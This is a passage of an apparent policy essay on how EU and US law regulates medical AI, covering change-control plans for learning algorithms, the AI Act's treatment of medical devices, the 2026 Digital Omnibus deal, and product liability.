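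The AI Act is more definite. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn on the market, it exempts changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. By this definition, planned retraining by the provider's own staff should also be exempt. Lawmakers have postponed these duties, so manufacturers have little experience of how much detail a plan will need.

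Medical AI must also comply with the device regulations, which are less flexible about changes to the algorithm. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, a 2026 article on gaps in European standards, finds no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that learn after sale. Any significant change to the algorithm requires a new conformity assessment, and the article warns that manufacturers may freeze their models as a result. A company could therefore plan a change properly under the AI Act and still need a new conformity assessment for it under device law.

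In *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 academic studies and found that some agreed standards were still missing, including those for managing changes. Some companies use the FDA's guidance to navigate the European process.

### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

American law has allowed planned changes since December 2022, when Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

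The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The manufacturer should describe each planned change, explain how it will develop and test the change and what result counts as a pass, and assess the benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

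The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The device must keep its intended use. In one of the agency's examples, a manufacturer plans to extend a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions to more smartphones. It can add a phone whose camera meets the plan's minimum specification without a new application, but it must apply before switching to heat-sensing cameras. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

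Updates may be automatic, so the plan can cover an adaptive algorithm. The agency says only that it "will consider" such plans, and it advises manufacturers to set clear limits on what the software may change by itself. Manufacturers can also propose different versions for different hospitals if they explain which local conditions justify the differences.

So both the EU and the United States have built their rules around plans made in advance, though Babic and colleagues had wanted regulators to put less weight on such plans. The two approaches are partly compatible, since the FDA's guidance includes questions about how the manufacturer will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, how it will track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. But these questions concern devices that have a plan, and a locked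 product without one can suffer from concept drift just as easily.

The guidance cites the system-view paper in a footnote and returns to the example of the patient monitor. In the FDA's version, the manufacturer has a plan to reduce false alarms while detecting about as many unstable patients as before. If the retrained program passes the tests in the plan, the company can release it. If the program also turns out to predict instability, and the company wants to advertise this, it must apply again because, the FDA explains, the plan contained no methods for testing predictions. The FDA does not mention that nurses might stop trusting the alerts, but a new application at least lets its reviewers ask about this.

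In June 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on human factors, the study of how people use a device and what errors they make with it. According to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), the agency also changed its application templates so that the subject comes up in every review, and more manufacturers may have to test their devices with users.

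## From the White Paper to binding rules for medical AI, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, fourteen months after the White Paper, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were meant to start later, in stages, but those for medical devices still haven't started. Since late 2025, the EU institutions have been arguing about whether the Act should apply directly to devices.

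### Which medical AI is high-risk

The White Paper had proposed a test of whether both an AI system's sector and its particular use were risky. For products that EU law already regulates, the AI Act relies on product law instead. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device regulations require a notified body to assess the device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI devices meet this condition, including software for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support.

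The program that marks possible tumours on mammograms falls into class IIa or higher, so it is high-risk, as it would have been under the White Paper. The ordinary appointment scheduler is not a device and remains outside the high-risk category. The new test is much easier to apply, since manufacturers have to determine a device's class anyway. It also removes the mismatch between risk categories that the Commission had left unresolved in 2020.

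The drawback is that the AI Act now depends on how device law classifies products. If lawmakers moved a type of software down to class I, it would normally leave the AI Act's high-risk category too, without any amendment to the Act.

The devices that fall outside are mostly those in class I and the lowest class of laboratory tests, which manufacturers assess themselves. EU guidance on software gives a class I example, an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive. The wording also appears to leave out software that a hospital builds for its own patients, because device law doesn't require a notified body for in-house devices. All of these must still comply with device law.

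Health software can also be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI, whatever the product. These include triaging emergency patients and deciding who is entitled to public health services. A hospital could therefore have a high-risk system that is not a medical device.

### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. The device regulations are in Section A, and the laws on aircraft, cars and trains are in Section B.

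High-risk products under Section A must directly meet the Act's requirements on training data, risk management, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Almost none of the Act applies to products under Section B. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's own law. Section B products are also labelled "high-risk", but the label has few consequences until the Commission writes those rules.

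Manufacturers of medical AI complain of double regulation because Section A makes them comply with two laws at once. The laws do overlap. For example, both require risk management and monitoring after sale. But the 2024 Act does not require separate assessments. Under Article 43, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, and the manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documents.

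### Two proposals in four weeks

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. The Commission left medical devices in Section A but proposed delaying the obligations that apply to them until the necessary standards and guidance were available, or until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

On 16 December the Commission took a different approach. Its bill to simplify the device regulations included an amendment that would move them from Section A to Section B. Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026) explain in *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* that the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to devices, and the Commission would have to create AI requirements within device law that take those of the Act into account. Manufacturers would go through only the device assessment. In *EU AI Act exemptions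 for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells calls this a disruptive shift.

The bill was a response to wider trouble with the device regulations. According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service, an evaluation had found that the regulations caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and uncertainty, and that patients had to wait longer for devices. Small companies probably feel this most, because a firm with fewer than 50 employees may have one person for all its regulatory work. Small and medium-sized firms make up around 90% of the industry, and most of them are below that size, according to the Commission's proposal, published by the Council of the EU.

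Table.Media's *Healthcare package* (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the Commission's procedure undemocratic and untransparent because it hid the change to the AI Act in a package on health. He had a point, since the bill went to Parliament's health committee while the committees for the internal market and civil liberties were handling the Omnibus. But three months later Parliament voted openly for the same change.

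### Parliament's position and the case for each section

Parliament adopted its amendments to the Omnibus on 26 March 2026, under the title *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Amendment 44 moved the laws in Section A to Section B, according to IPN's summary for device makers, *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament also wanted the duties for devices to start on 2 August 2028 even if the standards were ready sooner, whereas the Commission had proposed that date only as the latest possible start.

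MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, had campaigned for this. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes pathology software for detecting cancer. Device law already requires the company to show that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. In the association's view, a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without adding any meaningful safety check. The association makes the same argument about glucose monitors that contain AI, where the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device.

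This is a good argument against a separate procedure, but Article 43 had already ruled one out. It is weaker against the requirements themselves. Pathology software that works well on average in a clinical study may still do badly for a group of patients who were rare in the training data. The AI Act has express rules on representative data and bias, whereas the device regulations cover these only through general duties on safety and performance.

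The Act also places duties on hospitals, which device law mostly doesn't. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign competent, trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. Gerke and colleagues argued in 2020 that a regulator should look at the staff around a program as well as the program itself, and Article 26 is one of the few provisions in EU law that cover those staff.

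Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues against moving medical AI to Section B. The non-profit, which works on access to medicines, wrote the brief with the health law scholars Hannah van Kolfschooten and Barry Solaiman. They warned that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. MedTech Europe replied to such criticism that the move would not reduce oversight and would only place it within device law.

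Who is right depends on rules that nobody has written yet. If the Commission copied every requirement of the AI Act into device law, patients would lose nothing and manufacturers would have one law to read instead of two. Health Action International would be right if the Commission copied only half of the requirements or took five years to copy them. The December bill gives the Commission wide discretion, since it only has to take the requirements into account.

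### The deal of 7 May 2026

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, failed to agree on 28 April. They reached a deal early on 7 May, and the Council prevailed on medical devices, which stay in Section A. MedTech Europe regretted the outcome in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), published the same day, and noted that industrial AI had won an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany. The governments were evidently willing to exempt some products from the Act's direct requirements, but not medical devices.

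The start date for the high-risk duties for devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready. A later notice from MedTech Europe (2026) gives the original date for devices as 2 August 2026, but that was the date for the uses in Annex III, which moved to 2 December 2027.

Manufacturers got two other concessions. The Commission may limit particular requirements of the AI Act where device law already imposes equivalent ones. According to a recital in the agreed text circulated by the Council of the EU, product law can in certain cases protect people as well as the AI Act does, or better. The requirements on monitoring after sale look like an obvious candidate for the Commission to limit. Until it uses this power, manufacturers will have to comply with both laws in full.

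The negotiators also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only helps the user or makes a device more efficient no longer counts as high-risk merely because it is part of a regulated device, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. This change might exempt an assistant that helps staff navigate a scanner's menus, but it would not exempt the mammogram program, which is itself a device.

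The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. The delay matters for longer than a year, because Article 111 of the AI Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer that sells its mammogram program before August 2028 could therefore keep selling it without meeting the new data rules, as long as it makes no significant design changes. This gives manufacturers another reason to freeze an algorithm, besides those already in device law.

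### The reform of the device regulations

The Omnibus did not settle where medical devices belong, because the bill of December 2025 is still before Parliament and the Council. After the May deal, MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, called the bill the critical vehicle for resolving what the Omnibus had left open, and again asked for a single route through device law. Experts at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026 also called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

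The German Medical Association (2026) argued in July that if lawmakers insist on the move to Section B, it must not take effect until the replacement rules for medical AI are in force. Otherwise there could be a period in which neither the AI Act's requirements nor their substitutes applied. In a German-language statement of the same date, the association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) also rejected the phrase about taking the requirements into account, because the Commission could take them into account and still lower them. It wanted the bill to name human oversight and the duties of those who use the systems.

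The condition would place little burden on manufacturers. The AI Act's device duties do not apply before August 2028, so a move to Section B in 2027 would make no immediate difference. A gap would open only if the Commission had not finished its own rules by August 2028, and it has already missed its timetable for standards and guidance once. The association's condition would put the burden of another delay on manufacturers, who would have to comply with both laws for a while, rather than on patients.

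The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, opposes any exemption. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a September statement timed for a meeting of EU health ministers, it warned against a "sector exit" for medical devices alongside the device reform. Some of its members earn money from assessments as notified bodies, so it has an interest in the matter, much as MedTech Europe has an interest in cheaper assessments. A notified body would still assess the mammogram program under Section B, which makes the association's interest less direct, but it would have fewer requirements to check. The association also fears that the reform will reduce the number of independent tests. If the reform did so by letting more manufacturers assess their own software, that software would also leave the AI Act's high-risk category.

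On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted on its position. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* describes the reform as a plan to simplify device approval. The TÜV-Verband called the vote a missed opportunity for patient safety and warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. That reaction suggests the committee kept the move to Section B in some form, but it doesn't establish what AI provisions the adopted text contains.

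The committee's vote does not change the law. Parliament as a whole can still vote on the text or object to the committee's mandate to negotiate. According to the European Parliament's (2025) summary of the proposal, Parliament and the Council have an equal say on the bill. The governments would therefore have to accept in this bill what they refused in May. They had only reached the stage of a progress report, which the Council of the EU circulated in June. In July, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported that three-way talks with the Commission could begin at the end of the year. After a deal, both institutions would still have to adopt the text formally.

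A manufacturer planning a new product today can't know which law will contain its AI requirements in August 2028. Taylor Wessing advises companies not to wait, and to build the AI Act's requirements into the quality system and technical files they already keep for device law. This seems sensible, because most of that work would still be useful under Section B if the Commission carried the requirements over, and the company would need all of it if the reform failed.

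### Evidence on the effects

Nobody can yet measure how the AI Act's high-risk duties affect medical AI, because those duties don't currently apply to it. Supporters of the reform cite evidence of cost and delay from the device regulations, which have applied since 2021 and 2022. That evidence shows that European device law can delay products, but not how much cost or delay the AI Act would add. MedTech Europe's statements on the deal give no estimate either.

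Reviews of the research mostly find that the rules are unfinished. Semedo and colleagues reported missing standards, which supports the postponement, since a notified body can hardly check a program against a standard that doesn't exist. But device law also has gaps. For example, it doesn't address algorithms that learn after sale. These gaps count against the argument that device law is enough by itself.

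### Liability

The Commission's 2020 report on liability led to two proposals in September 2022, one of which became law. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over someone's fault, such as a patient who claims a hospital used a program carelessly. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. National law still governs such claims.

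The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update. The injured person still bears the burden of proof, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

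A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The choice between Section A and Section B could therefore affect compensation. Once the AI Act's accuracy rules apply to devices, a patient could presumably rely on a breach of them, but if device law ended up with weaker rules, the presumption would be harder to invoke.

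Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the 2020 commentary, and Mindy Nunez Duffourc examined both draft directives in a 2023 article in *npj Digital Medicine*. They argued that the directives left gaps for opaque medical AI, and that patients might be unable to sue either the manufacturer or the healthcare provider for some injuries. For example, the mammogram program might miss a tumour even though it is as accurate as its manufacturer promised and the radiologist who relied on it followed accepted practice. A court may then find that the program was not defective and the radiologist was not careless, so the patient would get no compensation from either.
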